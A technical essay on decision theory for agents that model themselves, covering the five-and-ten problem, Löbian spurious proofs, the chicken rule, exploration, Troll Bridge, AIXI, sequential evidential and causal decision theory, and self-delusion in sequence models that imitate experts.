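The arrow in the formula is material implication, the "if" of formal logic. $P \to Q$ is false only when $P$ is true and $Q$ is false, so it is true whenever $P$ is false. If the agent takes the five, $A=10$ is false, so $A=10 \to U=10$ and $A=10 \to U=0$ are both true, and neither shows what the agent would have received for taking the ten.

Ordinary counterfactuals don't obviously help, because the agent's program is fixed, so the output it does not give is mathematically impossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, explains that the orthodox semantics makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. Whales are mammals by nature, so on that view it is true both that their behaviour would differ if they were fish and that it would be exactly the same.

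These empty truths do no harm as long as the agent cannot prove, before it chooses, that it will not take the ten. Löb's theorem provides the missing proof. Suppose the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which are strong enough to express claims about programs and proofs. Write $\Box P$ for "PA proves $P$". Anyone who trusts PA would accept $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$. In 1955 Martin Löb published a proof that PA itself is far more reserved:

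$$\text{if PA proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

So PA can prove $\Box P \to P$ only when it can already prove $P$. For the proof, assume PA proves $\Box P \to P$, and let $S$ be a sentence built to be equivalent to "$\Box S \to P$". If PA proves $S$, then it proves $\Box S \to P$. It also proves $\Box S$, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that PA can carry out. So it proves $P$, and by the assumption $P$ is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that $\Box S$ implies $P$, which is equivalent to $S$. Since PA proves $S$, it also proves $\Box S$, and therefore $P$.

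When a sentence is about an agent that acts on proofs, the existence of a proof can make the sentence true, which doesn't happen with most sentences, such as one about prime numbers.

### How the agent comes to take the five

Let $P$ be the sentence "$(A=5 \to U=5) \wedge (A=10 \to U=0)$".

1. Suppose PA proves $P$.
2. The agent searches for proofs of this kind, so in time it finds this one, or another with $x > y$, and returns 5.
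3. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" is false.
5. So if PA proves $P$, $P$ is true. The argument has used nothing except the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove $\Box P \to P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no false step, and its conclusion is true. The agent takes the five because it has proved $P$, and $P$ is true because the agent takes the five. AIXI with a dogmatic prior, by contrast, believes something false about the world that one trial would refute. A longer search doesn't help the five-and-ten agent either, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

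The example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the five whenever its proof search succeeds and takes the ten only by default. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and also consider an agent that takes whichever bill its first proof favours. If that agent tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the legitimate proof is short and follows almost directly from the world's program.

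But the spurious proof is sometimes shorter than the genuine one. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) adds a long computation to the branch of the world's program that returns 10. The genuine proof must then work through that computation, while the spurious proof can skip it because it doesn't depend on what the branch returns. If the long branch returned 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice, but still because of the spurious proof.

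In the main construction of Slepnev's example, a program separate from the agent does the search. It gives the agent a proof that output 1 yields 5 and any other output yields at most 5. The agent checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem, so the agent outputs 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. Checking that proofs are valid therefore does not protect the agent from whoever chooses which proofs to supply.

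For agents that look up each output's payoff separately, the argument also requires that the agent know the order of its own search, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order*. The agent must know that it would find a proof of "$A=10 \to U=0$" before any proof that gives the ten a different payoff. Without this premise, we could not infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will find it. If that inference were always valid, the same argument would also show that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

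Benson-Tilsen then works out exactly when such an agent fails. The agent has a provability oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether PA proves a given sentence. For each output, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and keeps the first one that PA proves follows from that output. The payoff it keeps is the true one or, if PA proves that the agent will not emit the output, the first on the list. In the five-and-ten problem, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the five exactly when the first entry for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first entry for the five. For example, it takes the five if the lists start with 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, but it takes the ten if both lists start with 10.

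The failure depends on the agent comparing outputs. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes an agent that accepts any output it can prove will yield at least 7. This agent only needs to prove "if I emit this output, I get at least 7" for the output it actually emits, so the "if" part is true and the statement isn't vacuous. An agent with a fallback option loses this protection. Suppose it takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. To reject the ten, it must prove something about taking the ten, but once it rejects the ten, every statement of the form "if I take the ten, then..." is true.

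### Playing chicken and limiting the search

Nesov's fix, nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe", is to make the agent do whatever it proves it will not do. In Slepnev's 2011 model, the agent first checks, for each output $a$, whether its formal system proves $A \neq a$. If so, it outputs $a$ immediately. If it finds no such proof for any output, it looks for payoffs and chooses the output with the best one.

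In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "$A=10 \to U=10$" from the world's code. If it also proved "$A=10 \to U=0$", it could combine the two to prove $A \neq 10$. The rule would then make the agent emit an output that PA had proved it would not emit, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, the spurious proof therefore does not exist, and the agent takes the ten.

Benson-Tilsen shows that list-searching agents have essentially no other way to be safe. If they know only the outputs and the possible payoffs, they are guaranteed to choose the best output only if every list starts with the highest possible payoff. The agent would then assign that payoff to any output it could prove it will not emit, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. The result covers only agents that know every consequence of PA and their own search order, so it doesn't rule out other repairs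 for agents that know less.

Benson-Tilsen finds it unattractive that the chicken rule cripples an agent's knowledge of itself, and notes that it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also relies on the agent seeing every consequence of what it has proved. Garrabrant gives a counterexample in the discussion below *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018). A patchy theorem prover might never prove "I take the five" but still prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2". The second sentence would not trigger the chicken rule, so the spurious argument could use it instead.

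Earlier versions of the model limited the length of proofs, which avoids the need for an oracle. Slepnev objects that such a limit is an arbitrary constant that nothing in the world's program determines. Without a limit, the agent may find a spurious proof first and stop there. A related idea uses proof length as a test and counts "if $P$ then $Q$" as silly when the shortest way to prove it is to refute $P$. Slepnev answers that one can alter the formal system to lengthen chosen proofs, which makes the test give the wrong result.

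*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 2 and would take action 1 only if its theory were inconsistent, in which case it would receive 0. Garrabrant's criterion, which relies on proof lengths, implies that action 1 yields 0.

### Exploration

Real machines are never certain what their hardware will do, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty removes the problem. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still construct the spurious proof for the case in which it does. Uncertainty may also make the agent consider the wrong alternatives. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to turn out badly, because it assumes it would be malfunctioning. If it always goes left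 for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right path.

Garrabrant distinguishes such doubt from exploration, in which the agent actually emits each output occasionally. The difference matters in an example from the *Decision Theory* discussion. An agent and its twin run the same code, each chooses between five and ten, and both get nothing if they differ. A commenter had proposed that the agent always leave a tiny chance of either output when it reasons about itself, and treat its payoff as a linear function of the probability $p$ that it takes the ten. Since the twins match, the agent can prove that the payoff is $5 + 5p$. By a Löbian argument about the twin, it can also prove that the twin takes five, which makes the payoff $5 - 5p$. When it has two functions, the agent defaults to five, which completes the Löbian argument. The commenter replied that the twin's output has the same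 tiny chance attached, so neither proof of certainty should be available. I think a narrower form of Garrabrant's underlying complaint still holds, because someone has to decide which parts of the world get the protective doubt, and that decision already separates agent from environment.

An agent that uses logical induction can fail the five-and-ten problem even without a Löbian argument. Logical induction is a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and takes the bill with the higher expected payoff at market prices. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that the ten, if taken, will pay almost nothing. The agent takes the five, which voids the bet, so the trader loses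 nothing and can repeat the bet forever. As a result, the agent never takes the ten. Exploration would give the agent actual data, but the data may not describe the choice it faces.

Exploration ends this by making the agent emit any output whose market probability falls below a small number $\varepsilon$, so the trader sometimes has to pay. The agent then learns to take the ten on all but a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the rounds. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the others. Some experiments are also irreversible, such as the agent switching itself off.

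A subtler problem is that exploration shows the result of an output only when it is unexpected. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus 100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the five. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. An agent that nearly always takes the five gets about 5 + 99 = 104. When it explores, it gets about 10 + 99 = 109, because the market still gave the five a probability of about 0.99. The ten therefore always looks better by 5, and the agent shifts to it. The market soon expects the ten, and the payoff falls to about 10 + 1 = 11. The observations that led to the shift were accurate, but they didn't show what the agent would get by taking the ten regularly.

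Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals as a random exploratory step, the theft may go unpunished, since the interviewer could not predict it or may regard it as a one-off. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant with a settled policy of stealing. Whether an output is unexpected or habitual matters whenever something else in the world predicts the agent. The same difficulty is relevant to Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own later outputs.

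### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and exploration both make an agent take actions for reasons other than their merit. Troll Bridge, a decision problem that Demski wrote up from results by Sam Eisenstat, exploits this. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. Crossing safely has a payoff of 10, and staying put has a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The agent chooses the output with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put if there is a tie.

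Let $X$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves $X$, and the agent crosses all the same.
2. Staying put provably pays 0, so by its program the agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which amounts to a proof that the agent does not cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can confirm this by running the program. So PA is inconsistent.
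4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. This establishes $\Box X \to X$ within PA, and by Löb's theorem PA proves $X$.

The agent does not cross. That choice is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot prove the bridge safe. The agent's certainty that the bridge would explode is much odder, because PA is consistent and crossing would not change that.

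A probabilistic agent can still refuse to cross, even though a 1 per cent chance that its logic is unsound would give crossing an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Suppose the agent follows a chicken rule, crossing if it gives crossing probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent could prove that crossing pays −10, crossing would have the lower expected payoff, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the bridge would explode. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing pays −10. The agent therefore refuses however small the loss from an explosion, even if it is a millionth of a point.

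Random exploration does not solve the problem if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. On Demski's account, an agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on every round, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. It is disputed whether the argument applies to such agents. An agent that crosses because a rule of thumb puts the chance of success at 99 per cent has not proved anything about crossing, so its crossing may not imply that its logic is inconsistent. The reply is that such an agent still accepts a proof once it sees one.

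Evaluating an output by what it would reveal about the agent's sanity is a poor general method, although the agent's reasoning can be defended in this problem because crossing really would be a sign that something had gone wrong. A chess player who considers a surprising move does not assume that only an insane player would make it and that the rest of the game would therefore go badly. The agent at the bridge conditions on its output, much as in the earlier example with two universes, and treats what crossing would indicate as something crossing would cause.

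### What is missing, if anything

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that agents need a theory of logical counterfactuals, an account of what would follow if a fixed program returned something it does not return. The answer to the five-and-ten problem looks obvious to an outside observer, who can put a different agent into the same world and see what it earns. But this observer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and an agent inside the world has to find that separation for itself.

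A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that spurious proofs arise only because researchers have used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one, and that the limits of this substitute should surprise nobody. This explanation is right about the Löbian derivation, but it doesn't cover the market example, where the agent uses conditional bets instead of material implication and still gets stuck taking the five.

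One direct fix is to change what the agent may assume. A commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests removing the agent's source code from the axioms, adding "the agent returns 10" in its place, and working out the payoff, then doing the same for 5. This blocks the spurious argument, which used the source code to show that a proof would lead the agent to take the five. The commenter notes that the fix also restores the barrier between the agent and the world. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar substitution but sets it aside, because the model was meant to study agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction.

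Jessica Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, doubts that a theory of logical counterfactuals is possible, since reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before the agent chooses, it doesn't know its output, so it can use material conditionals. After it chooses, every conditional about the other output is vacuously true. A second agent with more computing power may find these conditionals vacuous from the start, so the two agents cannot easily agree on whether the choice was good. Taylor accepts that spurious proofs remain a problem for this view, that it probably needs a chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge then applies to it.

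Taylor's second alternative lets the source code vary with the policy. Suppose a robot learns that its code is A, does X, and then wonders what would have happened if it had done Y. Since code A returns X, a robot that did Y would have had different code, B, and would have read B when it looked. The imagined world is coherent, but it differs from the real one even before the robot acts, because its programmers wrote different code. A proof that code A returns X doesn't prevent the robot from evaluating Y, so she thinks the chicken rule becomes unnecessary.

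Demski objects in the discussion that the alternative world may differ too much from the actual one. Suppose going left has yielded 10 many times and going right yields 5. An agent that would still go right after all that experience must have unusual code, and the worlds most likely to contain such code may have very different rewards. If some of those worlds have extremely high rewards, going right could look attractive, and the agent would keep going right in order to be the kind of agent that lives in such a world. Taylor concedes that this is a problem but thinks the rival picture is stranger, since it requires imagining that a program that always picks the best option picked a worse one. She does not regard her proposal as a finished theory, and it does not specify which alternative program the agent should imagine. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange but still expected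 it to fail in this way. He would prefer to keep conditional probabilities but treat them as basic instead of defining them as ratios, which he believes could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

### Why the derivation does not reach AIXI

The spurious proof requires a sentence about the agent's own output that the agent's theory can prove false. AIXI's environment mixture contains no such sentence, because outputs enter it only as free inputs. The proof also requires the agent's program to be among the axioms, so that "the agent takes the five" follows from "a proof exists". AIXI cannot make this inference because it has no hypothesis that computes its own policy. It also doesn't choose outputs by searching for proofs, so a proof about its output would not cause it to emit anything.

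AIXI also compares outputs differently. An environment that gives a reward of 0.5 for input 5 and 1 for input 10 follows that rule regardless of which input it actually receives. If AIXI is certain that this is its environment and cares only about the next reward, it values the outputs at 0.5 and 1 and chooses 10. Being certain that it won't output 5 doesn't change either value, because AIXI calculates the value of 5 by running the environment on that input, not by evaluating a conditional whose "if" clause could be false. A bad prior can still lead AIXI to believe that 10 earns no reward, but that would be a mistaken belief about the environment.

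An agent with a joint mixture assigns probabilities to its own outputs, which is part of what the derivation needs. To produce a Löbian proof, it must also be able to reason from its own program to its own output, as a probabilistic agent that reads its own code might.

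## Conditioning on an output or intervening on it, over many steps

Unlike AIXI, an agent that models its own outputs needs a rule for what to assume when it considers an output it may not emit. In the example with two universes, conditioning and intervening led to opposite choices about a single output. Over many steps, the agent must also decide whether its past and planned outputs are evidence about the world. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* extends both rules to this setting and finds two versions of the evidential theory but only one of the causal theory.

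### An agent inside its environment

The model adds a hidden state $s$ to the history. The state might be the contents of a sealed box, an infection or the agent's own source code. The agent never observes it directly, but it can influence both the percepts and the agent's outputs:

$$\mu(s,h)=\mu(s)\prod_{i}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_{<i})\;\mu(e_i\mid s,h_{<i},a_i)$$

Here $h_{<i}$ is the history before step $i$. The factors follow the causal order, so each output and percept can depend on the hidden state and on everything earlier. The factor $\mu(a_i \mid s, h_{<i})$ is the agent's belief about how it behaves in each hidden state.

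This belief is deliberately inaccurate. The agent's real policy $\pi$ is deterministic, but $\mu$ must give every output a positive probability in every hidden state, because the agent cannot condition on an output with probability zero. Everitt, Leike and Hutter accept this mismatch and point out that an environment containing the agent might modify it, so that the agent does not produce the outputs it planned.

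The agent lives for $m$ steps and adds up the payoffs $u(e)$ of its percepts. The three theories value an output $a$ after a history $h$ as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
V^{\pi}_{\text{action}}(ha)&=\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a)\,\big(u(e)+V^{\pi}_{\text{action}}(hae)\big)\\
V^{\pi}_{\text{policy}}(ha)&=\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a,\pi_{\text{later}})\,\big(u(e)+V^{\pi}_{\text{policy}}(hae)\big)\\
V^{\pi}_{\text{causal}}(ha)&=\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))\,\big(u(e)+V^{\pi}_{\text{causal}}(hae)\big)
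\end{aligned}$$

The value of a history is the value of the output that $\pi$ emits there, and it is zero after step $m$. The condition $\pi_{\text{later}}$ means that all outputs from the next step to step $m$ agree with the plan. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting the output to $a$ and deleting the factor that links it to the hidden state.

The action-evidential agent therefore weights hidden states by $\mu(s\mid h,a)$, the policy-evidential agent by $\mu(s\mid h,a,\pi_{\text{later}})$, and the causal agent by $\mu(s\mid h)$. Each agent adopts a time-consistent policy, which emits the output with the highest value after every history. This rules out plans the agent would later abandon.

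Evidential theory splits because a later event can be evidence about an earlier one. For example, someone carrying an umbrella this afternoon is evidence about this morning's forecast. A later output can likewise be evidence about the next percept, so an evidential agent has to decide whether to count its planned outputs as evidence. Intervening on a later output cuts its link to the hidden state, so the output can affect only what comes after it. In the formula, the probabilities of the later percepts sum to one and drop out, leaving $\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$, the same as if the agent had intervened on the next output alone.

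### Newcomb's problem with an extra step

In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the closed box is full or empty. Everitt, Leike and Hutter give each state a probability of one half and let the predictor err 1 per cent of the time. Under conditioning, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both boxes is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000. Intervening leaves the chance of a full box at one half, so taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. The evidential agent would still take one box if the predictor erred 49 per cent of the time.

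The paper then adds a first step in two ways. In one version, the agent may look into the closed box for free before choosing. In the other, it may pay 300,000 for a contract that fines it 2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it signs, it does so before the predictor acts, and the predictor then expects it to take one box.

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
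| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents change their plans if they look in the box. Once an agent has seen the million, its output carries no further evidence about what the box contains, so it takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000. It would also take both if it saw that the box was empty. The policy-evidential agent values the plan "look, then take one box whatever is there" at 990,000, but the plan is not time-consistent because the agent wouldn't carry it out after looking. Both evidential agents therefore choose not to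 look, even though looking is free, and take one box. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

The contract has the opposite effect. The evidential agents refuse it because they already expect 990,000 without it, while the causal agent pays 300,000 to bind itself. By its own calculation, the causal agent would pay up to 499,000. That limit is too low, because the agent values refusing at 501,000 by assuming that the box is full half the time. A causal agent that knew it would take both boxes, and knew how good the predictor was, would expect only 11,000 from refusing and would pay up to 989,000 for the contract.

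### The toxoplasmosis problem

Newcomb's problem favours conditioning, while the toxoplasmosis problem, called the smoking lesion problem in older literature, favours intervening. A parasite makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats. Petting a kitten has a value of 1 and being infected has a value of −10. Half of all agents are infected. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Conditioning therefore gives petting a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting a value of −2, so the evidential agent doesn't pet the kitten. Petting doesn't cause infection, so under intervention the probability of infection is 0.5 either way. This gives petting a value of −4 and not petting a value of −5, so the causal agent pets the kitten and gains 1 whether or not it is infected.

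The sequential version begins with a choice about seeing a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. The model makes either choice equally likely in both states, so the choice itself carries no evidence. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten. An infected agent meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. The possible courses of events without the doctor are:

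| Course of events | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, falls ill at once | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | −10 |
| Infected, meets kitten, pets it | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 | −9 |
| Infected, meets kitten, leaves it | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 | −10 |
| Healthy, meets kitten, pets it | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 1 |
| Healthy, meets kitten, leaves it | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 |

The calculation starts at the last step, after a kitten has appeared. If an evidential agent leaves the kitten alone, its probability of infection is 0.02/0.42, or 1/21, and its expected payoff is −0.48. If it pets the kitten, the probability is 0.08/0.18, or 4/9, and the expected payoff is −3.44, so both evidential agents plan not to pet. For the causal agent, the probability of infection is 0.10/0.60, or 1/6, whatever it does. Its expected payoff is −0.67 if it pets the kitten and −1.67 if it doesn't, so it plans to pet.

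When the action-evidential agent evaluates skipping the doctor at the first step, it conditions only on that action. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.4, so skipping is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.29. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the agent goes. The causal agent values skipping at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.67) = −4.4, so it goes too.

The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its later plan. The plan must include an output for every history, even those in which the agent is already ill and its output makes no difference. The model assigns that output a probability of one half, so the agent falls ill and follows the plan with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. It meets a kitten and leaves it with probability 0.42. Conditioning on the plan therefore lowers the probability of falling ill at once to 0.20/0.62 = 0.32. Skipping the doctor is then worth −3.55, so the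 agent stays at home.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter explain this choice by saying that the agent takes its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence of health. With these numbers, however, the lower chance of illness comes from the idle output. If the plan left that output open, 84 per cent of infected histories would agree with it, compared with 80 per cent of healthy ones, so the plan would be slight evidence of infection. This is because an infected agent seldom meets a kitten that it could pet, and "if I meet a kitten, I leave it" is true of every history without a kitten, much as in the five-and-ten problem. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −5.12, and the agent would go to the doctor.

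They also consider whether such an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Usually it could not, because the improbable output would no longer be the best one once it rained, so a time-consistent plan would not include it. But this reasoning doesn't apply to idle outputs, which all tie for best. If the model gave some idle output a probability of only 0.1 after illness, planning to emit it would raise the value of skipping the doctor to −1.30.

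Everitt, Leike and Hutter judge the theories by how much their agents win. By that standard, the causal agent fails Newcomb's problem and the evidential agents fail the toxoplasmosis problem, so neither theory is adequate. But the failures have different sources. Newcomb's predictor is right about the agent 99 per cent of the time, whatever policy the agent adopts. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the petting rates of 0.8 and 0.2 cannot be true of an agent that never pets kittens, whether or not it is infected.

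Another weakness of the causal agent is that its choices depend on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. Suppose the model leaves out the contents of the box and records only that taking one box yields the million 99 per cent of the time. Every observable history keeps its probability, so the evidential values do not change. But the causal agent no longer has a hidden state to hold fixed, so it takes one box. Everitt, Leike and Hutter knew of no general rule for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

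### When a model takes its own output for an expert's

A self-model can also be wrong because it describes someone else. Large sequence models learn from records in which people chose the outputs, often using information that the records omit. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) examines what happens when such a model acts by emitting the outputs it predicts an expert would choose.

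Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on this behaviour predicts well when it only observes the expert. It assigns probability one half to the expert opening each box, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly assigns probability one to the prize being there. When the model has to act, it samples a box from its own prediction, adds that choice to the history and conditions on it as if the expert had made it. Because the expert opens only the box with the prize, the model then assigns probability one to winning, whichever box it sampled, although its actual chance is one half.

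Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own past outputs as interventions and to condition only on observations. With $\theta$ for what the expert knew and $o$ for the observation that follows the output $a$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

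The second update omits $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence the choice would have carried if the expert had made it. AIXI already updates this way.

A gambling example shows how strong the delusion can be. One of five slot-machine arms pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If a model imitates the expert and conditions on its own pulls, each pull of arm 3 multiplies by six the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any other arm. A loss should divide those odds by three, so a losing pull of arm 3 still doubles them. In one run of 20 pulls, the model pulled a wrong arm 19 times and won five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs with conditioning, and came to favour the best arm in all three runs with interventions.

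The second update requires a causal model, which a network trained only to predict does not supply. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method in which an expert sees $\theta$ but the learner does not. At each step the learner predicts the expert's choice, then samples an output and emits it. The expert then reveals what it would have chosen at that point, and the learner receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave that choice. The interaction continues from the learner's output, not the expert's. Learners trained this way come to predict the expert correctly after histories they produced themselves.

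Recorded demonstrations do not allow this, because once the learner's output differs from the recorded one, the record no longer shows what would have followed. Switching to another record that begins with the learner's output doesn't help, because the hidden $\theta$ may be different in that record. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues leave open.

Conditioning is harmless if nothing influences both the expert's choices and the observations, or if the learner can see whatever does. It is nearly harmless if the observations soon reveal that factor. It would also be correct if the choice itself determined which box held the prize. The danger is greatest when the observations reveal little and the model cannot gather more. A language model that writes that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers may continue as if the writer had read the menu. Asking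 a model for outputs that lead to a high score can have the same effect, because the request is also a choice, and the model wrongly treats it as evidence about its task.

This is a strong argument against conditioning on an output when the self-model is wrong, but a weaker one against conditioning itself. If the model in the box example correctly represented its choice as the result of its own coin flip, the probability of opening box 1 would be the same wherever the prize was. Conditioning would then leave the chance of a prize at one half, just as intervening does. In Newcomb's problem, the correlation between the agent's choice and the prediction remains even when the agent models itself correctly, and intervening discards it.

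Ortega and colleagues' remedy goes further than the sequential causal theory, which intervenes only on the output under consideration. Once that output is in the history, the causal agent also treats it as evidence. Suppose the causal agent pets the kitten and learns nothing from the next percept. Its probability of infection then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If a doctor offers a cure at a price of 6, the agent accepts, although a moment earlier it valued a cure at 5. An agent whose environment may have tampered with its outputs has some reason to learn from them, but this agent pets the kitten only because that is its policy.

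### Whether an agent can have probabilities for its own options

Both evidential theories assume that the agent has a probability for the output it is considering. Some philosophers deny that an agent can have such a probability while it is still deliberating, though they accept that observers can predict its choice.

Spohn's (1977) first reason is that bets, a standard way to measure probabilities, can't measure an agent's probability of doing something it is deciding whether to do. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates this with an agent that prefers B to A by 4 units. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A, the net gain is 5, so the agent takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but a net gain of only 2, so the agent declines it. Its willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds, so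 no betting odds measure its probability of doing A. Spohn's second reason is that the probability would be useless, because an agent chooses the option it likes most, however probable that option is.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that rational choice would be empty if agents assigned probabilities to their own options. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and can bet on its own choice. Since it can choose a and bet on a together, it should pay any price up to the full prize for that bet. If betting odds measure probability, the agent is then certain that it will choose a. But Levi holds that an option is available only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility. The agent is certain it won't choose b, so b is not available, and the principles of choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving the options no probabilities.

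Rabinowicz replies that both betting arguments show that bets are a faulty measure of an agent's probabilities for its own acts. Offering a bet on an act gives the agent a new motive for the act, which changes the probability the bet is meant to measure. He also objects that Levi prices a combination of act and bet instead of the bet alone. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi answers that an agent in control of its acts has no such doubt, since choosing the combination ensures both parts.

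Rabinowicz measures the probability without adding a motive. The agent is offered a bet on A with prize $S$ and price $C$, but someone else will decide whether it buys or sells the bet, and it has no idea which. Its expected gain is $P(A)S-C$ as a buyer and $C-P(A)S$ as a seller. A cautious agent, which judges the deal by the worse of the two, accepts only if both are zero, so $C/S$ equals $P(A)$. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete ignorance about the other party is rare, but his argument requires only that the arrangement be possible.

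Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues against Levi's assumption that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally. Even an agent with that certainty may not yet know which option is best, which is why it deliberates. Hájek adds that banning probabilities for an agent's own options would rule out many other probabilities too. If a man believes that his wife will worry if and only if he travels to Iraq, he would be unable to have a probability for her worrying while he decides whether to go. Some theories also make use of probabilities for one's own options. In Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, an agent raises the probability of options that look better than its present mixture, recalculates their values, and repeats this until the probabilities settle.

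Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, also allows beliefs about one's own current acts, but he does not defend evidential theory. He argues that these beliefs are so close to the causes of the act that a deliberating agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to evidential theory. To defend the ban on such beliefs against Hájek, Liu and Price appeal to the idea that people answer some questions about their own minds by looking outward. On this view, a person who asks "will I do A?" while deliberating answers it by considering whether to do A.

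Spohn is largely right that an option's overall probability plays no part in its value. According to a reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), "I am likely to do A, so I should" is always a fallacy, but having the probability does not commit anyone to it. In the toxoplasmosis example, if infected agents petted kittens 8 per cent of the time and healthy ones 2 per cent, the overall probability of petting would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. Petting would still imply an 80 per cent chance of infection, and its evidential value would still be −7. Conditioning depends on how the probability of an output varies between hidden states. The overall probability matters only when it is zero, because the conditional probability is then undefined.

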